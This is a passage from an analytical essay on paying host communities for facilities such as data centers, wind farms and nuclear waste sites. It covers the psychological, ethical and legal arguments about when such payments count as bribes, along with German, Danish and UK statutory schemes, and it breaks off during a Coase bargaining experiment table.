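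The theory also assumes that the developer knows more than the residents and that developers of harmful projects are more inclined to pay. People who have lived beside a landfill for years learn little from an offer of money to accept its expansion. If it is mainly considerate developers who pay, an offer is a good sign. If a law makes every developer pay by the same formula, residents can infer nothing about the proposed site from the payment.

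Bénabou and Tirole point out that rewards tend to be largest where people are most reluctant, so an observer who compares cases may conclude that rewards discourage people. A comparison of towns could make compensation look harmful even if it had raised support in every one of them. Experiments that assign offers at random avoid this problem.

### Things people refuse to price

Some people may object to the money itself, whatever it suggests about the project. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) defines a taboo trade-off as a comparison or transaction that violates deep intuitions about the integrity of a relationship and the values that go with it. People asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive as well as difficult. Someone willing to name a price for a friendship is not much of a friend, so naming it damages the friendship,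 an effect Fiske and Tetlock describe as "to compare is to destroy."

"Taboo Trade-offs," by Fiske and Tetlock, distinguishes four ways in which people organize their relationships. Under communal sharing, a group holds things in common without keeping accounts, as with clean air or a national park. Authority ranking puts people or claims in order of precedence. Equality matching keeps things even, as when everyone gets one vote. Market pricing compares different things by ratios, usually in money. People make trade-offs within any one of these fairly easily. Trade-offs between them can cause offense, and the worst reactions usually come when someone applies market pricing to what a community shares, for example by offering a town cash for its quiet or its view of the hills.

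In experiments by Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (*The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, 2000), people responded to the idea of trading sacred values for money with moral outrage and with moral cleansing, meaning acts that reaffirm those values. A larger sum does not answer this objection, but a different kind of compensation might. Boomsma and colleagues report that people judge exchanging a public harm for a public good more favorably than exchanging the same harm for money. Some Danes felt that payments for nearby wind turbines could not make up for lost tranquility.

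These limits can shift. According to Tetlock (2003), people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A tragic trade-off sets one protected value against another, such as a town's quiet against the survival of its school. Fiske and Tetlock add that officials escape blame by delaying, passing the decision to someone else or obscuring the trade-off. They suspect that reasoning openly about the trade-off is the least effective way to keep the peace. If they are right, a frank public discussion of compensation may not win people over.

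Kunreuther and Easterling (1996), in *The role of compensation in siting hazardous facilities*, concluded that compensation can win acceptance for landfills and prisons but has serious limits for facilities that people fear more. Protected values would explain this pattern if people refuse to trade safety for money. It would also make sense if people take an offer of money as a sign of harm, because most people have some idea what a landfill is like but much less idea what could go wrong at a nuclear waste repository.

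### Cheap votes and low offers

Suppose a town votes on a project that would pay each household $5,000, and a resident thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that her vote will decide the result. A yes vote is worth $5 to her in expected payment. If she gets $10 worth of satisfaction from voting no to show that the town is not for sale, she votes no, though she might well take the $5,000 if the choice were hers alone. Economists call this expressive voting, and it can lead a majority to reject a payment that each of them would accept privately.

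In the model, p_s is close to zero for a single voter, so even a slightly negative m_sr is enough for a payment to lower support. Expressive voting therefore explains the drop only in combination with something that makes a no vote satisfying, such as the bribe effect or a protected value. Otherwise, a payment would barely change votes in either direction. A hypothetical survey is an extreme case because an answer cannot trigger any payment.

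The simplest explanation is that the offer is too low. If b − e + r is still negative, a resident who cares only about her own gains and losses votes no. But she would also have voted no without the offer, so a low offer can explain why support fails to rise but not, by itself, why it falls. Support could fall if the offer shows residents that the developer is willing to pay, and some who would have voted yes hold out for more. Simora and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because only 10 percent of those who voted against their hypothetical power line called the compensation too low, while 37 percent took it as a bad sign.

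### Who gets paid, and whom the developer asks first

An offer can also fail because it seems unfair. Distributive fairness here depends on how much money people receive relative to what they lose. In the earlier example of a town vote, every home would receive $12,000, but the 100 homes nearest the data center would each lose $110,000. Those households have reason to object, and some of the other 900 might vote no on their behalf, even though they themselves would gain overall.

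Paying people according to their losses would remove that grievance, but putting a dollar figure on each family's lost sleep would make the pricing more explicit and could cause more offense. Boomsma and colleagues also mention that if developers pay only where they meet opposition, communities that raise no objection seem to deserve nothing.

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how a decision is made. In *Public Responses to Community Compensation* (Terwel, Koudenburg and Mors, 2014), participants judged a company planning an industrial project with adverse local effects. Some read that the company had consulted residents before deciding what to offer, and others that it had not. Those who read about a consultation thought the process fairer and the company more concerned with the local public interest. Participants also thought the company more concerned when it offered public goods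 than when it offered money to individuals. Those who saw more fairness and concern trusted the company more and expected residents to respond differently to the offer. But the participants were outsiders guessing at residents' reactions, and people who have to live with the project may care less about how the company arrived at its offer.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen if each explanation applied alone, though several may well apply in the same town. "More time" means months or years between the offer and the decision. Most entries are inferences from the theories, not findings.

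| Explanation | Does a larger sum help? | Does an in-kind benefit help? | Does a legally required payment help? | Does more time help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe effect | No, unless it is very large | Yes, if the whole town shares it | Yes, unless the government now seems to be the briber | Yes, if such payments become customary |
| Crowding out | Yes, above a threshold | Yes, if it feels supportive | Perhaps, if it feels less like control | No, lost motivation may not return |
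| Signal of harm | Yes, but by less than its face value | Only if it reduces the harm; a new fire station might suggest a fire risk | Yes, if every developer pays by the same formula | Yes, if residents learn about the harm from other sources |
| Taboo trade-off | No, and it may add to the insult | Yes, especially if it protects a similar value | Somewhat, if it makes the payment routine | Yes, if people come to see the choice as routine or tragic |
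| Expressive voting | Barely, unless the vote is close | Yes, if a yes vote now expresses care for the town | Somewhat, if a yes vote looks less like a sale | Only if the vote becomes close |
| Offer too low | Yes | No more than cash of equal value | Only if it is larger or more certain | Only if the offer improves |
| Distributive unfairness | Only if it goes to those who lose most | Only if those who lose most can use it | Yes, if the formula follows losses | No |
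| Procedural unfairness | No | Only if residents help choose it | Only if the law also requires consultation | Yes, if the developer consults residents and revises the offer |

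## Ethical arguments over when a payment is a bribe

Feeling bought does not settle whether a payment is a bribe, because a resident can feel bribed by a fair offer and an official can take a corrupt one without guilt. The philosopher Thomas Carson (not the Carson who proposed siting referendums with Mitchell) defined bribery as paying someone to violate a duty of their office or role. Paying a police officer to ignore a drunk driver is bribery because the officer has a duty to enforce the law.

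Breakey, Bossi and colleagues, ethicists at Griffith University in Australia, distinguish three senses of "bribe" in *Benefits or bribes* (2025). In the loosest, a bribe is any benefit that sways someone it should not, so a mother who uses cookies to get her son to clean his room is bribing him. In the strictest, the recipient breaks a legal duty of an official post. They choose a sense in between, in which the recipient violates a moral duty attached to a role, whether or not the law enforces it. Hardly any payment to a host community is a bribe in the strictest sense, because developers usually announce these payments and break no law, but the payments could still be wrong.

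### A landowner, an official and a voter

A farmer who sells a field to a data center developer may be a bad neighbor, but she violates no such duty, because the field is hers and no role requires her to manage it for anyone else. A county supervisor who votes on the permit does have a role, which is to apply the county's rules on behalf of all its residents. A supervisor who takes $50,000 for a yes vote has taken a bribe even if the project deserved its permit, because the duty covers the reasons for the vote as well as the vote itself.

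It is harder to say whether paying a resident who votes on the project in a referendum is bribery. She may sell her house, and perhaps the quiet around it, but her vote also affects other people's houses. Some people think a referendum is a count of preferences. On that view, a voter may properly consider only her own household, and a payment that changes her preference is an ordinary trade. Mitchell and Carson's plan to let towns sell their consent by referendum rests on this idea. Others think voters are something like a jury, and each should judge what is best for the town. On that view, paying voters is bribery even if every voter is paid, just as it would be bribery to pay all twelve jurors.

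### How a community benefit could corrupt a vote

Breakey and colleagues think of voters in roughly the second way. They discuss community benefit schemes, common at wind farms, in which a developer pays into a local fund, builds something such as a sports field, sells residents shares or promises local jobs. They accept that there are good reasons for such schemes. An offshore wind farm uses a public resource, so people nearby have some claim to a share of the profit, and anyone whose view or livelihood suffers has a claim to compensation.

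Breakey and colleagues find other defenses weaker. Companies like to present a fund as the act of a good neighbor, but they seldom give away large sums every year unless their profits depend on what the neighbors think. Saying that the community negotiated the payment doesn't help much either, because critics complain that the payment influenced the negotiation. A 2007 British government toolkit listed several defenses and concluded that nobody should regard the payments as bribes. Breakey and colleagues reply that money offered for a good reason can still sway people improperly, even if the developer never intended it to.

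Residents help decide a project's fate by voting, protesting, writing to officials or keeping quiet. Breakey and colleagues argue that citizens of a democracy have a duty to do these things conscientiously, by informing themselves and weighing the project's public benefits against its public costs. They may also have a duty to look after the local land and wildlife. But the developer pays only if the project goes ahead, which gives residents a reason to support it, and if the payment is large enough, some will stop asking how the project affects seabirds. Those residents have accepted a benefit for neglecting their duty as citizens, which makes the payment a bribe. In *Bribe or community benefit*, an article for general readers, Breakey, Sampford and Bossi connect this duty with the laws against paying people to vote for a particular candidate.

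Breakey and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to a paradox, because residents ought to take the money into account. A developer that offers nothing for the damage it does gives them a good reason to refuse. The same payment can therefore be both a proper reason to agree and a bribe, depending on how much it stops residents from considering anything else. They conclude that bribery of this kind is a matter of degree, with no sharp threshold.

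This makes the charge hard to prove in any particular town, since a voter who weighed the seabirds and a voter who forgot them may vote the same way. It is also inconsistent to call self-interest corrupting only when it favors the developer. A homeowner who votes no to protect the price of her house isn't weighing the public good either, and few people would call her corrupt. Suppose a data center would cost her $20,000. Without a payment, she has a $20,000 stake in voting no. A $20,000 payment removes that stake, so she can think about the town without thinking about her house. A $50,000 payment gives her a $30,000 stake in voting yes. If the worry is that self-interest distorts civic judgment, full compensation distorts it less than any other payment, including no payment.

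### Conditions for an acceptable scheme

Breakey and colleagues also put compensation first, but their reason is that compensating for harm is morally more important than sharing profits. They want the developer to compensate serious losses and meet ordinary expectations, such as paying its taxes and hiring locally, before it spreads money more widely. Otherwise the wider payments can isolate the people who lose most, like the 100 households nearest the site in the earlier town vote example.

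They also advise developers to keep benefits modest, pay them over many years and direct them to the whole community instead of a few people. They prefer benefits that serve a public purpose, such as subsidized rooftop solar panels from a wind company, because accepting them is somewhat public-spirited. Very large sums also create a danger that the community will use its power over the project to extort money from the developer.

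When a few households bear most of the harm, the advice to limit the size of payments conflicts with the advice to compensate residents, because compensating these households properly means giving a lot of money to a small group. Paying slowly also has a drawback, because a household that doubts the developer will keep paying values the promise much less. Limits on size and speed make more sense if they apply only to money beyond what a resident loses.

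Breakey and colleagues' other conditions concern the decision surrounding the payment. The developer should genuinely consult residents, and independent scientists should monitor the harm and publish their findings. Residents should hear about the benefits and harms together, because mentioning money first affects how they judge everything they hear afterward. If the developer raises it only after choosing a site, it looks like appeasement. The developer should also say plainly what the money is for. Wind companies tend to avoid the word "compensation" because it concedes that turbines do harm. Finally, the project has to make sense without the payment. If the objection to a wind farm is that it endangers migrating seabirds, paying the town does not address it.

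Breakey and colleagues apply these conditions to a 24-megawatt wind farm at Glenburg in Scotland. After the Scottish government overruled local authorities' rejection of the project, the developer offered £2,000 per megawatt per year, or £48,000 a year, without consulting the community. The rate was in line with similar projects, but Breakey and colleagues judge that residents were right to call it a bribe. The developer treated the residents with little respect, but the offer fits the definition of a bribe poorly. The government had already overridden the local decision, so the money could buy at most an end to the protests, and it is much less clear that anyone has a duty to keep protesting.

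Two other ethicists, Mike Hannis and Kate Rawles, proposed stricter conditions in a 2013 book chapter on payments to communities that host radioactive waste. They held that a community's acceptance is necessary for a site to be legitimate but not sufficient, because officials may have obtained it wrongly. *Groundhog Day for the Cumbrian Ostrich*, Hannis's later article on Britain's search for a place to bury its waste, summarizes their main conclusions. They argued that a trustworthy independent body, with no connection to the nuclear industry, must handle the compensation, and that the process must stay entirely separate from decisions about whether the rock is suitable and whether to build new nuclear power stations.

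Hannis thought that the British plans met none of these conditions. The government was offering £1 million a year to each of five shortlisted communities, rising to £2.5 million for the two that went on to test drilling, although geologists had surveyed the rock in detail in only one place. It had also approved a new power station at Hinkley Point, and that approval required an assurance that a burial site would be ready for its waste.

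The reason for keeping geology separate is much the same as in the seabird example. Money can make a town willing to host waste, but it cannot make the rock watertight. Keeping new power stations separate matters because existing waste has to go somewhere, and a town that accepts it doesn't add to it. If the same deal clears the way for more power stations, the town helps create more waste. A wind farm or a data center is more like that case, because the developer cannot build it unless some place accepts it.

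Hannis and Rawles trace the worry about bribery to people whom the facility may harm but who had no part in the agreement, including future generations. Breakey and colleagues think harm to outsiders makes a payment a bribe only when the recipient had a duty to consider those outsiders. In the case of the data center whose noise reaches 500 homes beyond the town line, the farmer who sold the field has helped to harm those households but has not taken a bribe. The town's voters may have taken one if their duties as citizens extend past the town line, which a definition of bribery cannot settle.

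### Whether a vote is something to sell

Some philosophers would object to attaching money to a vote even if the payment distorted nobody's judgment. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argues in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning* (2013) that putting a price on every human activity erodes some moral and civic goods. He objects both that poor people may sell because they have little choice and that buying and selling can corrupt the thing sold. The second objection applies even in a rich town. In a 2012 Atlantic essay, excerpted in The Rumpus' *What Isn't for Sale* (2012), Sandel lists civic duties among the goods whose proper value people have to settle before deciding where markets belong. He thinks a vote is a public responsibility, not the voter's private property. On this view, a developer who offers $5,000 a household for approval would be teaching the town to treat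 a shared decision as a source of income.

Sandel also worries about what happens to public spirit over time. Some economists regard altruism as scarce and want to save it for family, friends and problems that markets cannot solve. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Sandel answers that public spirit may grow with practice and "atrophy with disuse." The evidence on crowding out supports this empirical claim only indirectly. That students lose interest in a puzzle after someone pays them is weak evidence about a town's civic habits over twenty years.

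The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a related argument in her 1990 article *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*. People in a market don't have to justify what they want, and anyone who dislikes an offer can go elsewhere. Anderson argued that citizens should provide political goods together, on principles they can defend to one another, and that anyone who dislikes a decision should be able to argue against it. Attaching a check to a siting vote weakens that kind of debate, because a resident who simply wants the $5,000 doesn't have to give a reason, and a neighbor who expects to lose sleep has no argument to answer.

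Brennan and Jaworski, in *Markets without Limits*, defend the opposite view with the rule that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. Murder for hire is wrong because murder is wrong, not because of the fee. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* they also reject the objection that selling certain things sends a degrading message. They argue that the meaning of money is a social convention, and that people have reason to condemn the convention where it prevents useful exchanges. If every household would be better off with the data center and a check, and the town refuses only because cash looks dirty, it gives up large gains to preserve a convention about what money means.

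The rule that people may do for money what they may do for free seems to allow a resident to accept $5,000 for a yes vote on a siting proposal. But a judge may rule for the plaintiff for free, and nobody thinks the judge may do it for $5,000. Defenders of the rule can reply that a judge must rule on the merits, so ruling on any other basis would be wrong even without payment. This reply works, but it doesn't settle the siting case, because people who compare voters to jurors will say that voters have the same duty, and whether they do depends on what a vote is for.

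One practical objection to buying votes doesn't depend on anyone's view of citizenship. Suppose a data center would cost each of 1,000 voters $10,000, and each voter thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that her ballot will decide the result. Voting yes costs her $10 on average, so a selfish voter would sell her vote for $11. The developer could buy 501 votes for about $5,500 and impose $10 million of harm.

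Now suppose the developer must promise every household a check, paid only if the project passes, regardless of how the household voted. Each check must exceed $10,000 to win over selfish voters, so the developer must spend more than $10 million and will do so only if the site is worth that much. Individual votes are cheap to buy because each seller ignores almost all the harm her vote helps cause. Paying every household comes much closer to the bargain Coase described, at least when the harm falls evenly.

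### When the town is poor

A review of Sandel's book from the Independent Institute, a free-market American think tank, objects that when Sandel writes about what "we" should allow people to sell, he implies that government should enforce the answer. This objection is strongest when the people who want to sell are poor. In the early 1990s, the federal government offered money to communities willing to consider storing spent nuclear fuel, and many applicants were Indian tribes. Senator Tom Daschle of South Dakota called the process "tantamount to bribery."

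Sachs (1996), in *The Mescalero Apache Indians and Monitored Retrievable Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, examined the charge that such payments are bribes. The Mescalero, a tribe of 3,000 in New Mexico, tried for five years to host a storage site for more than 20,000 metric tons of spent fuel, first with the government and then with a group of electric utilities. Tribal leaders expected $250 million in benefits over 40 years, or about $2,100 a year for each member. The median income of Mescalero households in the state was $14,364, compared with $35,225 for households nationally.

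Sachs concedes that a voluntary system, like a siting auction, tends to send poor communities most of the facilities nobody else wants. He adds that affluent voters may like such a system because they can avoid the waste with a clear conscience. But he calls the bribery charge weak and paternalistic. If the government imposes a site, a poor community may get the facility without the money, and if outsiders block the deal, it gets neither. Kevin Gover and Jana Walker, two Native American attorneys whom Sachs quotes, called environmentalists who appoint themselves protectors of the Indians "unspeakably arrogant." Sachs thinks the critics really object to inequality, which refusing the money would not reduce.

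This is a good argument against banning payments, but it doesn't show that the resulting deals are fair. In the first section's data center example, residents with a veto could settle for anything from $5 million to $52 million. A poor town that needs money soon might take $6 million. After $5 million of harm, it would be $1 million better off, while the developer would gain $46 million. The deal is better for the town than a ban, but it is still a bad one. A legal minimum or good advice might get the town a better price. The federal program Sachs studied offered communities initial grants of $100,000, which they could use to get information from any source.

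Sachs allowed two exceptions. A community may be so poor that its decision is not really a choice, though he didn't think this was true of the Mescalero, who owned a luxury hotel, a casino and a ski resort. A community may also lack the information or freedom to give real consent, and he had serious doubts about the Mescalero's consent. In January 1995 members voted 490 to 362 against further negotiations. The leadership then organized a petition for a second vote, and six weeks later members voted 593 to 372 in favor. Sachs found some evidence of intimidation. The few opponents who worked for the tribal administration had lost their jobs, and a committee appointed by the tribal president ran the elections, with ballots counted in secret. Members also did not learn that the utilities would hold five of the nine seats on the board running the facility. The argument against paternalism assumes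 that the community made the choice, but in this case its leaders may have made it instead.

### Five tests and four payments

Most of these disputes are about who gets the money, what conditions are attached, what loss it compensates, how openly it is paid, and what duty the recipient has. The table compares four payments that a data center developer might make on these five points.

| Test | Supervisor gets cash for a vote | Protest leader gets a free house | Every household gets an equal check | Harmed households get their measured loss |
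|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money? | One official | One influential resident | Everyone in town | Everyone the facility harms, including opponents |
| On what condition? | A yes vote | An end to the protests | Approval of the project | The harm occurs |
| For what loss? | None | Perhaps her own, perhaps none | The same sum whatever the loss | Each household's own |
| How openly? | In secret | Usually in private | In public | In public, with published measurements |
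| With what duty? | To decide on the merits | To the neighbors who rely on her | Disputed | None that the money tempts anyone to neglect |

The supervisor's payment fails every test, but the condition and the duty alone would make it a bribe. It would still be a bribe if it were announced at a public meeting, even though the supervisor lives next door to the site and will suffer from the noise.

If the protest leader's house is the closest to the cooling fans and the developer offers to buy it on the same terms as the houses around it, she is selling what is hers. People often settle their own lawsuits this way. If the offer requires her to stop speaking, the developer is also buying her silence, and other people were counting on her to speak. This is less serious than paying the supervisor because she holds no public office. But her neighbors may have given her money, time and information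 because they believed she spoke for them, and buying her house does not compensate them. She would wrong them much less if she told them about the offer and stepped down before accepting it.

Equal checks are the hardest case. They are public and go to people who voted no as well as yes. Like a candidate's promised tax cut, which most people don't call a bribe, they pay every voter if one side wins. But the public funds a tax cut, whereas a company with a stake in the result funds the checks. Sandel and Anderson would have reason to object to any such check. Someone who thinks of voting as a count of preferences would instead object to the size of the check relative to each loss. A household that loses $2,000 and receives $12,000 comes out $10,000 ahead, which gives it a reason to ignore the family that loses $110,000.

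Payment for measured loss is the least like a bribe, because it doesn't reward anyone for an opinion. An opponent receives as much as a supporter with the same loss, and a household that receives exactly what it loses has no financial reason to vote either way. Someone still has to measure the losses, which is difficult when, for example, a family's lost sleep must be estimated from noise readings. The payment also doesn't address a resident's concerns about seabirds or people not yet born. Hannis and Rawles would keep money out of the discussion of such concerns altogether.

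## What the law lets a developer pay for

A farmer may sell a field to the highest bidder, but a council may decide whether a data center can go there only on grounds valid under planning law, which do not include the developer's willingness to pay. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the permit is close to inalienable, because officials hold the power to grant it on the public's behalf and may not trade that power. Courts still let developers pay, mostly for harm their own projects cause.

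### A wind turbine in Gloucestershire

Resilient Energy Severndale wanted to put a single 500-kilowatt wind turbine on farmland in Gloucestershire, England. It promised that a community benefit society, a business set up to serve local people, would run the turbine and give 4 percent of its turnover to a local fund every year for 25 years. The local plan had not set the land aside for development, but the council granted permission in September 2015, counting the donation in the project's favor and making it a condition. Peter Wright, a local resident, challenged the permission in court.

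Wright won at every stage of *R (on the application of Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd*, and in 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the council should have ignored the developer's community donation. A council must weigh its development plan and any other "material considerations," and the judges decided what counts as material using a three-part test from the older *Newbury* case. A condition on a permit must serve a planning purpose, fairly and reasonably relate to the development, and not be so unreasonable that no reasonable council would impose it. If a council could lawfully require something as a condition, it may also count it in the project's favor.

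The donation failed because it was for the general good of the community and made no difference to how anyone used the land. Lord Sales, who wrote the judgment, called it a way of "seeking to buy the permission sought," as quoted in TLT's *Supreme Court confirms planning permission cannot be bought*. Lord Justice Lloyd had called it axiomatic in 1986 that planning permission cannot be bought or sold. Lord Sales's reasons for the principle were that it stops councils from holding out for money unrelated to the proposed use of the land and keeps them deciding on the planning merits.

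The government had been encouraging such funds. In its 2014 guidance on wind farms, it promised that host communities would be "recognised and rewarded," though it said the payments were voluntary and were not compensation. A minister joined the appeal on the council's side. The judges ruled that Parliament had set the limits on what councils may consider, and that ministers could not change them by issuing policy.

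The ruling lets a developer set up a community fund, provided that the council disregards it in the planning decision. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* notes that wind developers already routinely stressed that their contributions had no bearing on that decision. Oddly, a fund may win over everyone in the village, but the council must decide as if it did not exist. Breakey and colleagues worry that money will distract residents from their civic duties, but the law requires only the council to disregard it.

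The rule can block good bargains of the kind Coase described. Suppose a turbine would spoil a view that local people value at £100,000, and the developer offers them £150,000. The residents would rather have the turbine and the money, but a council that ignores the money sees only the spoiled view and may refuse. The rule accepts this because a council that could count the money would have a reason to approve whichever project paid best and to find fault with projects that paid nothing.

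### American limits on what a permit may cost

American courts reached a similar rule through property rights. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, so a local government might try to avoid paying by demanding land or money as a condition of a permit. Justice Amy Coney Barrett set out the limits on such demands in *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), drawing on three earlier Supreme Court cases.

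*Nollan* (1987) requires an "essential nexus," or real connection, between a permit condition and the reason for regulating the land. California officials would grant a permit for a beachfront bungalow only if the owners let the public cross their land. According to Mondaq's *Permit Conditions And Impact Fees Subject Of Recent U.S. Supreme Court Decision*, the officials' stated purpose was to protect the view of the ocean, which a right to walk across the beach does not protect. *Dolan* (1994) adds that a condition must also be roughly proportional to the development's impact.

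*Koontz* (2013) extended both requirements to demands for money. *Leveling the Playing Field*, a commentary on these cases, recounts that officials had denied a landowner a permit after he refused either to shrink his project or to pay for unrelated improvements to government land. In *Sheetz*, a couple wanted to put a small prefabricated house on their land. The county charged them a $23,420 traffic fee, based on the building's type and location and not on the traffic their house would cause. California's courts had exempted the fee from the requirements because elected legislators had adopted it. All nine justices rejected that exemption, but they left the state courts to decide whether a fee on a whole class of projects must match each project's effects as closely as a demand made of a single owner.

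Barrett gave the example of a planning commission that grants a permit only if the landowner hosts its holiday party in her backyard or pays for the party at a pub. The landowner would probably agree if the permit was worth more to her than the party cost. Barrett, quoting *Nollan*, called such a condition "an out-and-out plan of extortion."

As a rough example, if a data center's construction trucks will do $3 million of damage to county roads, the county may charge about $3 million to repair them. Charging $10 million for the roads would fail the proportionality test, and charging anything for a swimming pool would fail the nexus test.

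These cases protect the person who pays. A developer that willingly buys the town a swimming pool has no reason to sue, and a neighbor who objects cannot claim that the town has taken the neighbor's property. Wright, by contrast, was a neighbor who overturned a payment that both the developer and the council wanted. American neighbors may have other grounds under state zoning law, but the main national limits on willing payments are bribery laws.

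### Bribery, votes and data center offers

Anti-bribery laws make it hard for a town or county to accept a benefit openly offered in exchange for its approval, according to Daniel Metzger of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, whose view Hoplamazian reports in *Want an animal shelter?* (Spotlight PA, September 2026). But Metzger says officials can sign binding agreements about a project's potential harms, which might limit its use of water and electricity or make the company pay to improve the emergency services it may need. Informal donations are often allowed, but a town can't always enforce them.

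A town that wants something unrelated to the project, such as a new park, is in an awkward position. If the contract makes the park a condition of the permit, the contract looks like a sale of the permit. If the developer only says it intends to pay for a park, the town may have nothing to enforce when the site changes hands or the company goes bankrupt. A promise related to the project, such as capping noise or paying for a fire engine, avoids both problems.

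The timing of a payment also matters. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main federal law against bribing state and local officials does not cover a reward that an official accepts after acting, without a prior agreement. State law may still forbid such rewards. Companies building a data center near Saline, Michigan, offered $10 million for the city's recreation center once it was clear that the project would go ahead. An offer made that late could hardly have bought the approval, but it may lead officials in other towns to expect similar gifts if they approve a project.

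Federal law makes it a crime to pay people for voting when a federal office is on the ballot, and states have their own vote-buying laws for other elections. In Hazle Township, the developer NorthPoint proposed paying every household $10,000 if it is allowed to build. If township officials make the decision, vote-buying laws wouldn't apply because residents don't vote on the project. If a referendum decided it, opponents and supporters would receive the same payment, as with the equal checks in the previous section, and the offer's legality would depend on the wording of the state's law.

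A supervisor who lives in Hazle Township would presumably receive the $10,000 too, which would give them a personal financial interest in voting yes. Ethics rules often excuse an interest that an official shares with the whole public. That may be enough legally, but it will not reassure residents who already call the offer a bribe.

### Payments fixed by statute

A legislature can remove much of the suspicion of bribery by setting the payment in law, which leaves the developer and the community less to bargain over. Three European countries have done this in different ways.

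| | Payment | Who receives it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (federal scheme) | Up to 0.2 euro cents per kilowatt-hour that a turbine or solar park generates | For wind, municipalities with land within 2.5 km of the turbine | The operator, or taxpayers if the electricity is subsidized |
| Denmark | The estimated fall in a home's value, if it exceeds 1 percent | Owners of homes near wind turbines | The wind developer |
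| United Kingdom | Up to £250 a year off electricity bills for up to 10 years | Households within 500 meters of new or significantly upgraded power lines and substations | All electricity customers |

#### Germany

Germany had to deal with its bribery laws directly. Under section 331 of the German Criminal Code, an official who accepts an advantage for carrying out official duties commits a crime, even if the advantage goes to someone else. *Die Landesgesetze zur finanziellen Beteiligung von Gemeinden und Einwohnern* (von Ammon and Wegner, 2025), a study of the laws on sharing revenue with communities, explains that "someone else" can be the official's own municipality. A turbine that generates 12 million kilowatt-hours a year would earn the surrounding municipalities at most €24,000 a year under the federal scheme. Without an exemption, prosecutors might investigate a mayor who accepted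 that money for the town, even if the mayor kept none of it.

Section 6 of the Renewable Energy Sources Act provides the exemption. Agreements within its limits, and offers to make them, do not count as an advantage under sections 331 to 334 of the code. The agreement must be in writing, and the municipality must not give anything in return. The cap is partly meant to protect local officials from accepting sums too large to justify. For solar parks, the two sides may sign only after the municipality has adopted its plan for the land. LEKA MV (2022), a state energy agency, warned municipalities that signing earlier remained punishable. Wind companies may sign before they have a permit, because the authority must issue one if the project meets the legal requirements, which leaves little for a payment to influence.

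The federal payment is voluntary because lawyers doubted that the federal government had the constitutional power to compel it. Some states have passed compulsory schemes, and in 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld one in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern that makes wind companies offer residents and municipalities at least a 20 percent share in each project. By November 2025, eight states had such schemes. Brandenburg charges €10,000 per turbine per year. Saxony charges 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for turbines approved from 2026. In North Rhine-Westphalia and Saarland, the company and the municipality negotiate, and if they can't agree, the authorities can order the company to pay 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

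The free bargaining over price that Coase's theorem relies on brings back the criminal risk. Von Ammon and Wegner point out that a municipality has no legal claim to a particular sum until the parties agree on one, so anything beyond the federal limits could again count as an advantage. Saarland sets no upper limit, while Brandenburg's flat charge leaves nothing to negotiate and so creates no such risk.

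Evidence that the payments increase acceptance is weak. The Constitutional Court accepted surveys in which people called a share of the revenue important to them, and otherwise deferred to the legislators' judgment. *Rechtsgutachterliche Kurzstellungnahme kommunale Beteiligung nach dem EEG* (2025), a legal opinion on the website of the industry association bne, calls the federal scheme a success because companies have used it so widely. That shows that companies and town halls like the scheme, but not that neighbors object less. Von Ammon and Wegner add that one resident with a lawsuit can delay a wind farm that everyone else accepts, and that environmental groups, which can also sue, get nothing from most of these schemes. The federal scheme was still in force in the summer of 2026, when, according to Bündnis Bürgerenergie's *Stellungnahme zur EEG-Novelle 2027* (2026), the economics ministry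 presented a draft of a new version of the act.

#### Denmark

Danish law has required wind developers to pay for lost property value since 2009. Public appraisers estimate how much a planned turbine will reduce the value of a home, and the developer owes the owner that amount. This scheme comes closest to paying each household its measured loss. Unlike the property-value guarantees described earlier, it pays owners who never sell, but it still leaves out renters and any loss that doesn't affect a home's price. Some Danes in Boomsma and colleagues' review felt that payments could not make up for lost tranquility. They were objecting either to the exclusion of such losses or to the idea of compensating for them with money.

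#### The United Kingdom

The British scheme is the newest and the least closely tied to loss. Under the UK government's *Scheme design for bill discounts for transmission network infrastructure* (2026), a house 50 meters from a pylon gets the same £250 as one 490 meters away, and a house just past the boundary gets nothing. Second homes and empty properties qualify, but businesses on commercial contracts do not. Underground cables don't count, because burying a line spares the neighbors the sight of it. The money is therefore closer to a thank-you than to compensation, and a household whose home lost £20,000 in value would recover at most £2,500 in total.

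The scheme is cheap, though. For a line that passes 500 homes and serves a million customers, like the one in the first section, paying the full discount for ten years would cost £1.25 million, or £1.25 per customer in total. Working around bottlenecks in the network cost about £1.7 billion in 2024, so the scheme could pay for itself if it shortened delays even slightly.

Nobody knows yet whether it will. Ofgem's *Proposed methodology for Electricity Bill Discount Scheme cost allowance decision* (2026) gives a start date of 1 April 2027, but as of August 2026 the government had not yet put the detailed regulations before Parliament. Walker and colleagues' result on legally required payments is mildly encouraging, but it concerned a wind farm. Many of the 243 responses to the government's consultation came from a campaign in East Anglia against new overhead lines. The campaigners said they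 would prefer the network companies to offer to buy people's homes instead of a discount.

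## Bargaining in the laboratory and after lawsuits

Although a council is not allowed to sell a planning permit, a homeowner can accept money to put up with noise. Economists have tested whether people make such trades when they are free to. Students in laboratory experiments usually do, but neighbors who have just fought each other in court seem not to. The known bargains between polluters and whole communities are few and unusual.

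### Two students and a payoff chart

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published the first well-known experiment on Coase's theorem in 1982. A coin flip made one of two students the "controller," who could pick a number from a chart that set both students' earnings. McAdams (1998) gives one of the charts in a review of experiments on law and economics.

| Number chosen | A earns | B earns | Total |
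|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

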